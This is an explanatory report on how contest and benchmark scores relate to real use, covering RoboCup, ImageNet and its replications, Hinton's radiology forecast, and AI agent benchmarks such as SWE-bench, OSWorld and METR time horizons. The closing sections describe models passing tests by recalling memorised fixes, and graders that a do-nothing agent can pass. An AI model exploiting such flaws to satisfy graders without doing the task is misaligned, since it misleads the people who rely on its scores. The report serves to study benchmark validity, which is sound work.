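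Football skill does not always carry over to a new robot body. Normile's *Human-Free Kick* reports that in 2002 Hiroaki Kitano, one of RoboCup's founders, thought teamwork methods from the wheeled leagues could quickly pass to humanoids once the hardware was good enough. But Tech United, eight times world champion on wheels, went out in the preliminary round of a humanoid tournament in Beijing in August 2025, with two losses and a draw, according to Cursor's *Tech United ends in Humanoid Robot Games prelims*. This was only a first attempt, and B-Human, which adapted much faster, had already spent years with a smaller humanoid.

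Much smaller changes caused problems in Incheon. UT Austin Villa's robots had trouble finding the ball on a field larger than the one at home, and the team spent much of its first two days adapting its software to a borrowed robot with different cameras. The Bit-Bots' software kept detecting the robots' silver feet as balls, so the team covered the feet with black tape and retrained the software on images in which it had made this error.

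### Matches against people

Wheeled robots have come closest to a good result against people. In 2022 Tech United drew 4–4 with the professional women's team of the Portuguese club Vitória SC and won on penalties. But TU/e's *Tech United recaptures European robot soccer title in Portugal* reports that the women were "by no means playing at full strength" and gave the robots plenty of space.

Humanoids have further to go. Rossi played for a human team that beat the winning humanoids at RoboCup 2025, though she found the robots "surprisingly fast". In June that year, Asia Business Daily's *China Hosts First Humanoid Robot Soccer Tournament* included a comparison of humanoid players to children of five or six. Under the league's 2015 plan, humanoids would play competitive games against eight amateurs in 2030 and follow full FIFA rules in 2040.

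Speed is one obstacle. Rossi says some robots can walk almost fast enough to call it running. In Incheon, the Bit-Bots tested a true run, in which both feet leave the ground. Endurance is another obstacle, since a professional match lasts 90 minutes. A standard pitch is also large. At 105 by 68 metres, it has 23 times the area of the largest field in RoboCup's 2026 rules.

Stronger robots are harder to make safe. In 2010 the biggest humanoids, some over 40 kg, could not survive a fall and were a danger to people nearby, so they took turns dribbling and shooting instead of playing matches. Until recently a person had to walk behind each large robot to catch it. A robot powerful enough to win the ball from a professional must also be safe when the two collide. Gerndt and colleagues suggested soft outer shells and joints that give way under force.

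The head of Booster told Taipei Times (2025) that robots must be "completely safe" before they play against people, and proposed friendly matches in which the result doesn't matter. The federation expects to end up with two classes of robot, one able to play with children of up to ten and the other with teenagers and adults. Neither class would have to beat a professional team, so robots could be safe enough to play with schoolchildren long before they could win a World Cup match.

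### What reached use

Kitano and colleagues predicted that even their first subgoal would "undoubtedly" produce technologies that would affect a broad range of industries. Because they named no product or year, no result could prove them wrong, and nobody could have used the prediction to plan.

RoboCup later added contests for rescue, home-service and factory robots. Their tasks are much closer to real jobs than football is, but winning a home-service contest doesn't show that any household would buy the robot. In *Re-Imagining RoboCup* (Visser, 2025), the federation's president announced that humanoids would enter the home, work and rescue leagues, and that international contests for wheeled and simulated footballers would end after 2027. After these changes, results from one kind of robot will be an even weaker guide to the next kind.

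In at least one case the technology moved from rescue to football. Robotis developed a humanoid called THOR-OP for disaster response and to compete in a later DARPA contest. A University of Pennsylvania team modified it and won the AdultSize title with it in 2014.

There is better evidence that RoboCup trains people, as the DARPA races did. B-Human's 2026 team had ten students and a doctoral candidate, supervised by two academics. At the University of Hertfordshire, Rossi helped set up an undergraduate robotics course built around the contest. The manufacturer of the Bit-Bots' robots had lent them only until the end of the tournament, but gave the team seven new ones after it showed that it could write good software for them.

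Universities that had no part in developing Booster's robots have also bought them and now depend on them for research and teaching, which is a real use. But they bought the robots largely to compete in RoboCup, so the sales are weak evidence of demand outside robot football.

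## ImageNet, photo search and radiology

RoboCup's changing rules make its scores hard to compare across years. The ImageNet contest, which ran from 2010 to 2017, had a much more stable test, so its winning scores give a fairly clean record of progress. The winning methods reached consumers within months, in software for searching personal photos. In radiology, they have mostly become tools for doctors, although one of the contest's winners had expected software to overtake doctors by now.

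### Five guesses at a thousand labels

Entrants trained their software on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, then used it to name the objects in 100,000 new ones whose labels the organisers kept hidden. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain that the photographs came from Flickr and other search engines. Paid online workers checked that each one showed the intended object. The 1,000 categories included 120 breeds of dog, and every category had the same number of test photographs. The test set did not change between 2012 and 2014.

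Each photograph had one official label, although many showed several objects. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per photograph and counted an error only if none matched the label.

| Year | Winning error | Fall from the year before | Entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | 35 |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% | 15 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% | 29 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% | 81 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% | 123 |
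| 2015 | 3.6% | 47% | 157 |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 16% | 172 |
| 2017 | 2.3% | 25% | 115 |

The error rates up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the 2015 rate comes from ImageNet's official results. The last two error rates and the entry counts come from the organisers' slides, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017). All the figures are for software trained only on the contest's own data.

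The 2012 drop was the largest in percentage points. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won with a convolutional neural network, later known as AlexNet. This kind of network passes an image through many layers of small filters, which it learns from examples instead of following rules that engineers write. The runner-up had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, although the organisers had made the test a little harder by replacing 90 categories with dog breeds. Nearly all the year's progress came from one entry. By 2013 the vast majority of teams used convolutional networks, and developers of driverless cars adopted learned recognition for their cameras.

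The error rate fell by the largest proportion in 2015, when Microsoft's team cut it almost in half. Because the rate was already low, this removed only three mistakes per hundred photographs. The organisers ended the contest after 2017.

### The human score

Many people remember ImageNet as the test on which machines overtook humans, whose error was about 5%. That figure comes from one person.

Russakovsky and colleagues had two people take the test, with a list of the 1,000 categories and 13 example photographs of each. The first practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 at about one a minute and got 5.1% wrong. Google's GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, got 6.8% of the same photographs wrong. The second person practised on only 100 photographs, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong, about twice GoogLeNet's 5.8% on that sample.

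Even the first person's error rate, measured on 1,500 photographs, has a margin of error of about one percentage point either way. Microsoft's "Surpassing Human-Level Performance" reported an error rate of 4.94%, less than 0.2 points below that one person's. The 2015 contest winner's 3.6% was a clearer lead, but still over the same person.

The test also measured how well people knew the list of categories. Some 37% of the first person's errors were confusions between similar kinds of animal, such as breeds of dog, and another 24% occurred because the person did not realise the right category existed. GoogLeNet rarely had trouble with breeds, but about a fifth of its errors involved very small or thin objects, such as an ant on a flower stem, and 13% involved photographs with a colour filter. The person made no errors with small or thin objects and at most one with filtered photographs. The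 two similar scores therefore came from different abilities, and GoogLeNet lacked abilities that people use all day.

Russakovsky and colleagues predicted in 2014 that people would soon be able to beat the best software only with significant effort, expertise and time. The prediction came true within about a year, but it was about scores on a test they ran themselves. They left open how machines would compare with people on more complex image understanding.

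### New photographs by the same recipe

A test that thousands of researchers have used for years may stop measuring what it once did, because they keep whatever happens to work on its photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building a second test. They took 10,000 Flickr photographs uploaded in about the same period as the originals, and hired workers on the same platform with the same instructions. They then ran existing models on both sets, mostly counting only each model's first guess.

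Every model's accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. Recht and colleagues equated the loss with about five years of progress.

They considered three explanations. Chance was too small, since a sample of 10,000 pins the score down to within about one point. If researchers had fitted their models to the old photographs, newer models should have lost the most, because they came out of more rounds of tuning. But the ranking hardly changed, and the relationship across models was close to a straight line:

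new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored one point higher on the old test scored on average 1.1 points higher on the new one, so newer models lost slightly less accuracy. The remaining explanation was the photographs. Recht and colleagues concluded that, despite their care, the new ones were slightly harder.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the difference to a measurement problem. Recht's team had matched the two sets by the share of workers who agreed that a photograph showed the labelled object. This share is noisy when each photograph gets only a few votes, so some ambiguous photographs look clear by chance. After collecting more votes and correcting for the noise, Engstrom and colleagues could explain all but about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop.

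The correction makes the models look better, but it also makes their scores harder to interpret. If a subtle difference in how people select photographs can change accuracy by eight points, a score such as 83% depends on the selection as well as the model. The ranking of models was much more trustworthy than the scores themselves, so people could rely on ImageNet to choose between two models but not to estimate how often either would fail in a product.

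The gap has since narrowed. *DINOv3* (2025) compares leading image models. Three of the best scored 88.4% to 89.3% on the original photographs and 81.4% to 81.6% on Recht's new ones, a drop of seven or eight points. Their scores on the new photographs were about three points higher than Recht's formula predicts. The paper also lists a 2023 model, tested slightly differently, that scored 83.2% on the new photographs, about the same as the best model in Recht's study scored on the originals.

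### Odd angles, sketches and wrong labels

People usually photograph a chair upright and from the front, but ObjectNet's 50,000 photographs show objects in unusual poses, from varied angles and against varied backgrounds. Of its 313 categories, 113 overlap with ImageNet's, according to *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026). Other ImageNet variants use sketches, or real photographs that standard models had misclassified. The table gives results from *DINOv3* for six models that first learned from other images. The researchers kept each model fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top of it, using ImageNet's training photographs.

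| Model | ImageNet | Recht's new photographs | ObjectNet | Sketches | Photographs chosen because models failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 81.6% | 80.2% | 71.9% | 89.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 81.6% | 78.6% | 71.8% | 84.6% |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 81.4% | 79.0% | 71.3% | 86.9% |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 79.5% | 66.4% | 65.4% | 81.7% |
| Web-DINO | 85.9% | 77.1% | 69.7% | 64.0% | 71.6% |
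| Franca | 84.8% | 75.3% | 54.5% | 49.5% | 56.5% |

DINOv3 is 1.1 points ahead of its predecessor, DINOv2, on ImageNet but 12.6 points ahead on ObjectNet. Web-DINO and Franca also differ by 1.1 points on ImageNet, but by 15 on ObjectNet. By 2025, models with similar ImageNet scores could differ greatly in how well they recognized an object lying on its side.

The high scores in the last column are less impressive than they look. Researchers chose those photographs because an earlier generation of models failed on them, so any model with different weaknesses would do much better than that generation did.

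A sketch keeps an object's outline but loses its colour and surface texture, and even the best models do worse on sketches than on photographs. The contest's organisers saw early signs of this weakness in 2014, when they found that a best-case estimate of the entries' accuracy was 94.6% for objects with a little texture and 90.5% for objects with none. Natural objects tend to have more texture than manufactured ones and were also easier for the software, but the difference remained when the organisers looked at each group separately.

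Software can also guess an object from its background, such as a boat from the water around it. To test whether software had learned the object or its surroundings, the organisers added a task in 2011 that required a box around the object as well as its name. In 2012 the Toronto entry's error rose from 16.4% to 34.2% when it had to supply the box too. This is only weak evidence that it relied on backgrounds, because drawing an accurate box is a separate skill. By 2017 the winning error on this task was 6.2%.

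Training specifically for ImageNet can make a model worse at recognising other kinds of images. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports that further training on ImageNet's photographs raised the ImageNet score of CLIP, a model that learned from captioned images on the web, from 68% to 81%. Its score on paintings, toys and other renditions of the same objects fell from 78% to 66%. A buyer who saw only the ImageNet scores would have thought the retrained model better overall. Combining the original and retrained versions kept the ImageNet gain and recovered most of the loss on the other images.

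Some official labels are also wrong, though estimates of how many differ widely. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test photographs and found five errors, or 0.3%. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues relabelled 31,250 photographs from a companion set with public labels. Their annotators listed every object that belonged to one of the 1,000 categories. They found more than one in 38% of the photographs, and in 14% the official label was not on their list.

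The newer figure is probably closer to the truth. The original workers only had to confirm a suggested label, which made it easy to let a plausible mistake through. But 14% may be too high, since the categories include near-synonyms such as "notebook computer" and "laptop". The new labels also contain errors. When annotators rechecked photographs where the answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o differed from theirs, they adopted or added its answer in about half the cases.

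Models trained on ImageNet learn the mistakes in its labels. EVA-02, the best model in Kisel's comparison, matched the official label on 90.1% of the photographs. Since the annotators rejected 14% of the official labels, EVA-02 must have reproduced a rejected label, or a synonym of one, on at least 4% of the photographs. Under the new labels, the score of GPT-4o, a 2024 chatbot model, rose from 76.4% to 82.4% while EVA-02's stayed level, which cut the gap between them from almost 14 points to under eight.

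The newest chatbot models still have trouble with images of other kinds, including the easy visual questions in Kelly and colleagues' test.

### Did better scores help with practical tasks?

Companies rarely need to sort photographs into ImageNet's categories, so they take a network designed for ImageNet and retrain it on their own images. Networks that score higher on ImageNet help them only if they also perform better after retraining. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested whether they do, using 19 networks, from AlexNet to designs from 2022, on six image collections that experts had assembled for a practical purpose. The table covers only the networks that scored above 70% on ImageNet, and puts each collection's own measure on a scale of 0 to 100.

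| Collection | Gain for every 10 extra points on ImageNet |
| --- | --- |
| Proteins in human cells | 2.9 |
| Animals in automatic wildlife cameras | 1.1 |
| Melanoma | 0.5 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 0.2 |
| Eye damage from diabetes | 0.1 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.0 |

On four of the six datasets, a decade of later refinements brought almost no improvement. For the eye photographs, Fang and colleagues could rule out the explanation that the task is easy and every network was already near the maximum. They measured agreement with clinicians on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the winner of a public competition on the same images had reached 0.936. With more training data and more artificial variation in the images, a modest network from 2015 reached 0.896, while a deeper version with a better ImageNet score got 0.890. The improvement came from data and training methods, not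 from a better ImageNet network.

Earlier work, by contrast, had found that ImageNet scores predicted performance well on 12 other image collections. Fang and colleagues found that all 12, like ImageNet, consisted of images gathered from the web. ImageNet scores predicted performance well on other web images but poorly on images from a clinic or a satellite.

The trend on practical tasks looks much stronger when the oldest networks are included. The switch from hand-written rules to large convolutional networks improved results on nearly every task, but later gains in ImageNet accuracy often didn't carry over. A forecaster in 2013 would have been right to treat ImageNet as evidence that machine vision had changed. By 2017, another percentage point took just as much work to gain but was much weaker evidence.

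### Photo search within a year

In May 2013, about seven months after the Toronto team won the contest, Google released a search tool that found people's own photographs by the objects in them. *Improving Photo Search* (Rosenberg, 2013), a post by Google's image search team, explains that users no longer had to label each photograph by hand and could search for thousands of concepts, from flowers to jet skis. The Next Web (2013) tried the tool that month and found that its computer vision worked "pretty well". Google included the feature in Google Photos in 2015 and uses it to introduce convolutional networks in its course for programmers.

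Photo search was unusually close to the contest task. Russakovsky and colleagues describe the contest's purpose as estimating what photographs contain so that people can retrieve them and software can tag them automatically, which is almost a description of photo search. Most of the test images were snapshots that people had put online, much like those in a user's own library. Use in industry was also one of the contest's original goals, according to ImageNet (2017). It was therefore fairly safe to infer that real use would resemble the test, which is one of the inferences needed to estimate from a contest score when a capability will reach real use.

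The product could also tolerate many errors. The 2012 winner missed the official label on one photograph in six even with five guesses, but a user who searches for "turtle" and gets a tortoise loses only a second. Under the break-even rule for unreliable systems, if a wrong result does a tenth as much harm as a right one does good, a search tool breaks even when only 9% of its results are right. Users can check the results by looking at them, and they can still scroll through their photographs as they did before. Google also combined the image software with text tags and the data that cameras store in each file, so the search did not depend on the image software alone.

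Google already had the photographs, users and computers, and it needed no one's permission to add photo search. Google Research's *Building a deeper understanding of images* later described progress in the contest as "directly transferable" to photo search, YouTube and self-driving cars. Image recognition was nearly all that photo search required, but it was only one component of a self-driving car.

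### Hinton's forecast

In November 2016, four years after his team's win, Hinton spoke at a machine learning conference in Toronto. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the family of methods that includes AlexNet, would do better than radiologists within five years. Many retellings leave out a qualification quoted in The New Republic, "It might be 10 years." The New Republic also quotes his remark that there were already plenty of radiologists.

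The ten years ended in November 2026, and the profession has grown in that time. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that by 2025 the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. The American College of Radiology expected the national supply to rise by 26% over the next 30 years. The average radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). In the New Republic, a doctor in training described the largest shortage of radiologists in history, with some centres months behind on scans.

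Some of these numbers bear on the forecast more than others. The Mayo Clinic is one famous hospital, and its growth of about 5% a year is far above the national projection of less than 1%. High pay suggests a shortage of radiologists, but it doesn't show whether software reads scans better than radiologists do. In its headline, *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) contrasts the forecast with a shortage of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area. Technicians operate the scanners, whereas Hinton's claim was about the doctors who interpret the images.

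*I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, by the economist Joshua Gans, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would perform the diagnostic task from his recommendation that medical schools stop training radiologists. Hinton had the expertise to make the prediction, but the recommendation also depended on how many scans doctors would order, what else radiologists do and who is responsible for mistakes. The recommendation was bad advice, since anyone who began training in 2016 has entered a profession that is short of staff. The doctor in the New Republic knew a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions, so the forecast may have added slightly to the shortage.

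Hinton has partly backed down from his prediction. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, he told the New York Times in 2025 that he had focused too narrowly on image analysis and had been wrong about the speed but not the direction. He said AI was making radiologists more efficient and accurate instead of replacing them.

Some evidence supports that milder version. One Mayo Clinic radiologist finishes each kidney scan 15 to 30 minutes sooner with software she helped to build, according to a New York Times article reprinted as The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) lists software that detects abnormalities, measures tumours and moves urgent scans up the queue, and some that drafts a preliminary interpretation. Research has also advanced. In September 2026, Sina's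 *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026) reported that the journal Science had published a paper on a general-purpose medical imaging model from Alibaba. Like a contest win, a journal article reports results under conditions the researchers chose, so it does not establish how well the model would handle the queue of scans at an ordinary hospital.

Hospitals have therefore deployed the technology, but it has not reached first service where a radiologist still reads every scan. The radiologist supervises the software much as the employee who sat in Waymo's early taxis supervised the car.

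### Why a scan is harder than a snapshot

An error in radiology can be fatal, so the break-even success rate is far higher than for photo search. It is also harder to reach, because most diseases are rare among the people doctors scan for them, whereas ImageNet had equal numbers of every category. Suppose a program detects 95% of tumours and correctly clears 95% of healthy patients, and is used on 1,000 people, five of whom have a tumour. It would find all or nearly all of the five, but would also raise about 50 false alarms, each of which someone has to examine. On a test with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, 95% of the same program's alarms would be correct.

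Checking the output is also much harder in radiology than in photo search, where anyone can recognise a turtle. Wu argues that you cannot safely hand over a task unless you understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. How much effort checking takes depends on the output. A radiologist can see at a glance whether an outline follows the edge of a kidney, but she has to read the scan herself to confirm that it contains nothing abnormal. This favours tools that measure over tools that declare a patient healthy, even if both are equally accurate.

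Hospitals differ in their scanners, settings and patients, which is another form of distribution shift that standard tests often leave out. Fang and colleagues used eye photographs from several clinics and cameras but split them at random, so the networks were trained and tested on images from the same clinics. Their wildlife test likewise used only camera locations that were in the training data. A good score on such a test is much stronger evidence of how a network will perform on the next patient at the same hospital than at a hospital across the country. The hospital sepsis model, which used patient records rather than images, illustrates the risk because it did well only in internal validation.

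Finally, reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. A commenter in the online discussion *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* says that radiology is mostly image-guided surgery, such as blocking a blood vessel. That is probably an exaggeration, since many radiologists spend much of their day interpreting scans. But some do perform such procedures, and software that only reads images could not do these for them, even if it read perfectly.

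Radiology software can be useful while hospitals go on hiring radiologists. In a hypothetical example, suppose reading scans takes 60% of a radiologist's time and software halves that time. Each scan then needs 30% less of her time, so a hospital with a fixed number of scans could manage with 30% fewer radiologists. But if the number of scans rises by 43%, the hospital needs as many radiologists as before, and with any further growth it needs more. Employment depends on demand for scans as well as on the software, and a contest score doesn't measure that demand.

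### Is the delay mainly institutional?

Some people would defend Hinton's forecast by arguing that software could already read the images, and that regulation, liability and professional habit keep radiologists in place. The same commenter takes the forecast to mean that by November 2026 deep learning should be able to replace radiologists completely, apart from any legal requirement for a trained physician.

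The best argument for this view is that a program may be good enough to work unsupervised even if no one uses it that way. If the rules require a doctor's signature, a program that equals the doctor and one that falls slightly short will both end up as assistants, and we can't distinguish them using employment figures. No such rule applied to photo search, which spread as soon as it worked.

But institutions have let AI in. The Mayo Clinic built its own kidney tool and uses it, while still adding radiologists. A centre that is months behind on its scans also has good reason to adopt anything that safely saves doctors' time, even if a doctor must still sign off. If software could do nearly all the reading and leave only a brief confirmation, we would expect those backlogs to shrink quickly even under existing rules. They had not done so when the New Republic article appeared, eight years after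 the forecast. This evidence is not conclusive, because hospitals buy new systems slowly and some of the backlog may come from a shortage of technicians.

The technical evidence also counts against the institutional view, at least for the first five years of the forecast. Networks that did better on ImageNet were almost no better on eye disease and only a little better on melanoma, and Fang and colleagues cite several earlier studies with similar results for medical images. Progress in the contest was therefore improving diagnosis far more slowly than Hinton's timetable required.

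Phoenix offered a cleaner test of what was delaying robotaxis, because Waymo kept an employee in most of its cars there even though the law allowed it to run them empty. An equivalent test in radiology would require a place that lets software report scans alone, and results from many hospitals on unselected patients. If the software matched radiologists there and hospitals elsewhere still could not use it, the remaining delay would be institutional. On present evidence, rules and liability help explain why a radiologist still signs the report, but the software's limits and the rest of radiologists' work better explain why they are still so busy.

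## What benchmarks for AI agents measure

ImageNet's organisers could grade an answer by comparing it with a label. An AI agent works with tools and can often finish a task in several acceptable ways, so organisers of agent benchmarks have to supply a working computer and decide what counts as finished. In both SWE-bench and OSWorld, a program checks the end result, regardless of how the agent reached it.

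### Repairing a program

SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and users report problems. A programmer who fixes a problem often submits tests along with the change to check that it works. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected about 90,000 submitted changes from 12 Python projects and kept 2,294 that resolved a reported problem and made at least one failing test pass.

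One task concerns Sphinx, a program that produces documentation. A user reported that Sphinx wrongly formatted a section called "Other Parameters" when a certain setting was on. The researchers gave a model this report and the relevant code from before the repair. The model edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. The researchers applied the edit and ran the human programmer's tests, which the model had not seen. One test switched the setting off and got the wrong output, so the model received no credit.

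An edit must also not break anything that worked before, and half the tasks have 51 or more extra tests to check this. The best model of 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

### Operating a desktop computer

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents 369 tasks for a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can be reset after each attempt. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a task that begins with a spreadsheet open at 260% zoom. The user complains that the cells are too big and wants to zoom out a little. The agent receives a screenshot, a text description of the screen, or both, and replies with a line of code that moves the mouse or presses keys. It then sees the new screen and continues until it declares the task done or runs out of steps. A script then checks the zoom level. Any level below the original passes, so an agent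 would get full marks even if it shrank the sheet to an unreadable 10%.

Computer science students who had not used the programs before completed 72.36% of the tasks, typically in about two minutes each, while the best model completed 12.24%.

High scores on the benchmark do not always require skill with a mouse and windows. Epoch AI found that an agent can complete about 15% of the tasks by typing commands in a terminal, and can replace much of the clicking with short programs in another 30%.

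### Rising scores and retired tests

| Benchmark | Earlier best score | Later best score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74.9% (mid-2025) | About 95% (2026) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 23.3% | 80.3%, eight months later |
| OSWorld | 12.24% (2024) | 90.2% (August 2026) |
| OSWorld 2.0, tasks finished | 20.6% (June 2026) | 44.3% (later in 2026) |

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 from 1,699 original SWE-bench tasks that software engineers had reviewed for fairness. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that one of its older models did not consistently solve and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark.

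Some of the flawed tasks must be passable, because models have scored above the maximum of about 84% that would apply if none were. gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8* lists 88.6% for that model and a score 6.4 points higher for Claude Fable 5. The models may have passed flawed tasks because they knew things that the task descriptions left out.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but soon withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

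OSWorld is close to saturation, where scores are too near the maximum to separate good systems from better ones. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists 86.0% for Claude Fable 5 working alone and 90.2% for the best complete system. Epoch AI judged about 10% of the tasks seriously faulty, so little room for improvement remains. These scores are only loosely comparable with those from 2024, because the organisers revised most of the tasks in July 2025 and kept editing them afterwards. The students' score of 72.36% also comes from the original version.

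A saturated benchmark can still be useful. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a case study of a benchmark for reproducing research results, argues that replacing a test as soon as accuracy is high wastes a chance to study agents' shortcuts, efficiency and reliability, and how well they work with people.

### Measuring tasks by the hour

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates an agent's time horizon instead of using fixed percentages. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the agent completes 50% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the method, explains that METR paid people to do software tasks, with a bonus for speed or success. Each task's length was the geometric mean of the times taken by people who completed it. METR gave the same tasks to AI models and calculated how their success rate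 fell as tasks got longer.

The fitted curve has this form, where t is the task's length, h is the time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

The success rate is 50% when t equals h. In February 2026 the longest estimate of h was 14 hours 30 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.6. Its horizon for 80% success was only 1 hour 3 minutes. Those two figures give a k of about 0.53, which implies a horizon of about 14 minutes for 90% success. A person who hears that an agent "can do 14-hour tasks" could easily expect it to be dependable on one-hour tasks, but it would fail about one in five of them.

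The time horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, doubling about every seven months. After METR revised its tasks in early 2026, a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, calculated that the horizon had recently been doubling about every 3.6 months. Its author expected the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027.

Estimates of long time horizons are based on few tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task collection from 170 to 228, but only 31 of the 228 take people eight hours or more. A commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* pointed out that the model succeeded on a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours, but on about half of those lasting four to 16. Task length alone cannot explain that pattern. With so few tasks, the subject matter of a handful can shift the estimate.

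The human times are uncertain too. METR counted only people who succeeded, and stopped everyone after eight hours. This excludes many slow workers and makes hard tasks look shorter than they would be for a typical employee, which lowers the horizon of any agent that can do them. Most of the tasks involve software, so a 14-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do 14 hours of a lawyer's work.

### Short tasks with complete instructions

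In most benchmark tasks, the organiser tells the agent everything it needs to know or leaves the right file open on the screen. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the laboratory that built the original, has 108 tasks in which the agent must find more of the information itself. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

One task is to file an expense claim. The agent has to read the right amount off messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank account, and find the employee's details in an old report. A new email arrives partway through and changes the task. The records contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent needs to stop and ask.

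Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the tasks in the revised OSWorld but only 20.6% in OSWorld 2.0. Incomplete instructions explain only part of the difference, because OSWorld 2.0 also has longer tasks and stricter scoring, but the pattern of failures suggests that they explain a large part. Agents handled the individual programs well, but they missed messages that arrived mid-task, guessed instead of asking the user, and did worst when they had to work out facts that nobody had stated.

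The new tasks are still partly artificial. Companies seldom share their real workflows, so about 90% of the tasks came from a small group of trained annotators, who often learned the software from tutorials.

Scores have already risen a long way, but some count only completed tasks while others give partial credit. Graders check an average of 27 points per task, and an agent completes the task only if it passes all of them. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* lists Claude Opus 5 at 44.33% for completed tasks and 77.67% for partial credit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Claude Opus 5 at 72.6%, which matches the partial-credit score in Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard*. Anyone who mistook 72.6% for the share of tasks completed would greatly overestimate how much work the model could complete unaided.

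### Tests in place of a human judge

Automatic tests often reject a good repair that differs from the expected one, even though a human reviewer can recognise that it is good. In one SWE-bench Verified task, a user wanted a diagram tool to read the type labels in Python code. The original programmer added a new function named `get_annotation`, and the tests look for a function with that exact name. The task description never mentions it, so an agent that writes an equally good function under another name fails.

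OpenAI found tests this narrow in 35.5% of the tasks it audited. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the task description did not request. These percentages would be lower across the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that its model had trouble with.

Tests can also be too lenient. Engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro judged that the tests for 9.4% of its tasks could accept an incomplete fix. Jimenez and colleagues had warned from the start that passing tests does not guarantee reliable code, and reviews by project maintainers support this.

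Some organisers use a language model as the judge, which allows more open-ended tasks but adds another source of error. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison on 30 industrial scenarios. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.74 to 0.82 between human experts and 0.61 with an AI judge. OSWorld 2.0 limits the effect of such errors by basing only 11.53% of the total score on model judgements.

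### Answers in the training data

SWE-bench's problems and their solutions are on the public web, where AI companies collect training data. OpenAI tested whether models had been trained on them by having one model prompt three others about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact wording from the task description, for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both the wording and the fix when given only a task's identification number.

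This shows exposure but not how much the exposure raised scores, because a model that can recite a solution might also have been able to solve the task without having seen it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description, which is a better clue. In one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly request. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter.

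On a 500-task benchmark, 31 tasks make up 6.2 percentage points of the score, about as much as the best score rose in the six months before OpenAI stopped using the benchmark. Lucky guesses may account for some of the 31, but exposure could also have helped with ordinary tasks that this count leaves out.

In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues compared models' performance on tasks from before and after the start of that year and found little difference for most models. The models solved under 5% of the tasks in either group, so the comparison could not have detected a small effect.

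### Passing without doing the task

An agent can also satisfy a grader without doing what the user wanted. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an audit in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in an airline booking benchmark. Some customers in the benchmark request changes that the airline's rules forbid, so leaving the records untouched is the correct result. An agent that scores 50% on such a test may have completed very few bookings. The audit found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular agent benchmarks and flawed grading in seven of the ten.

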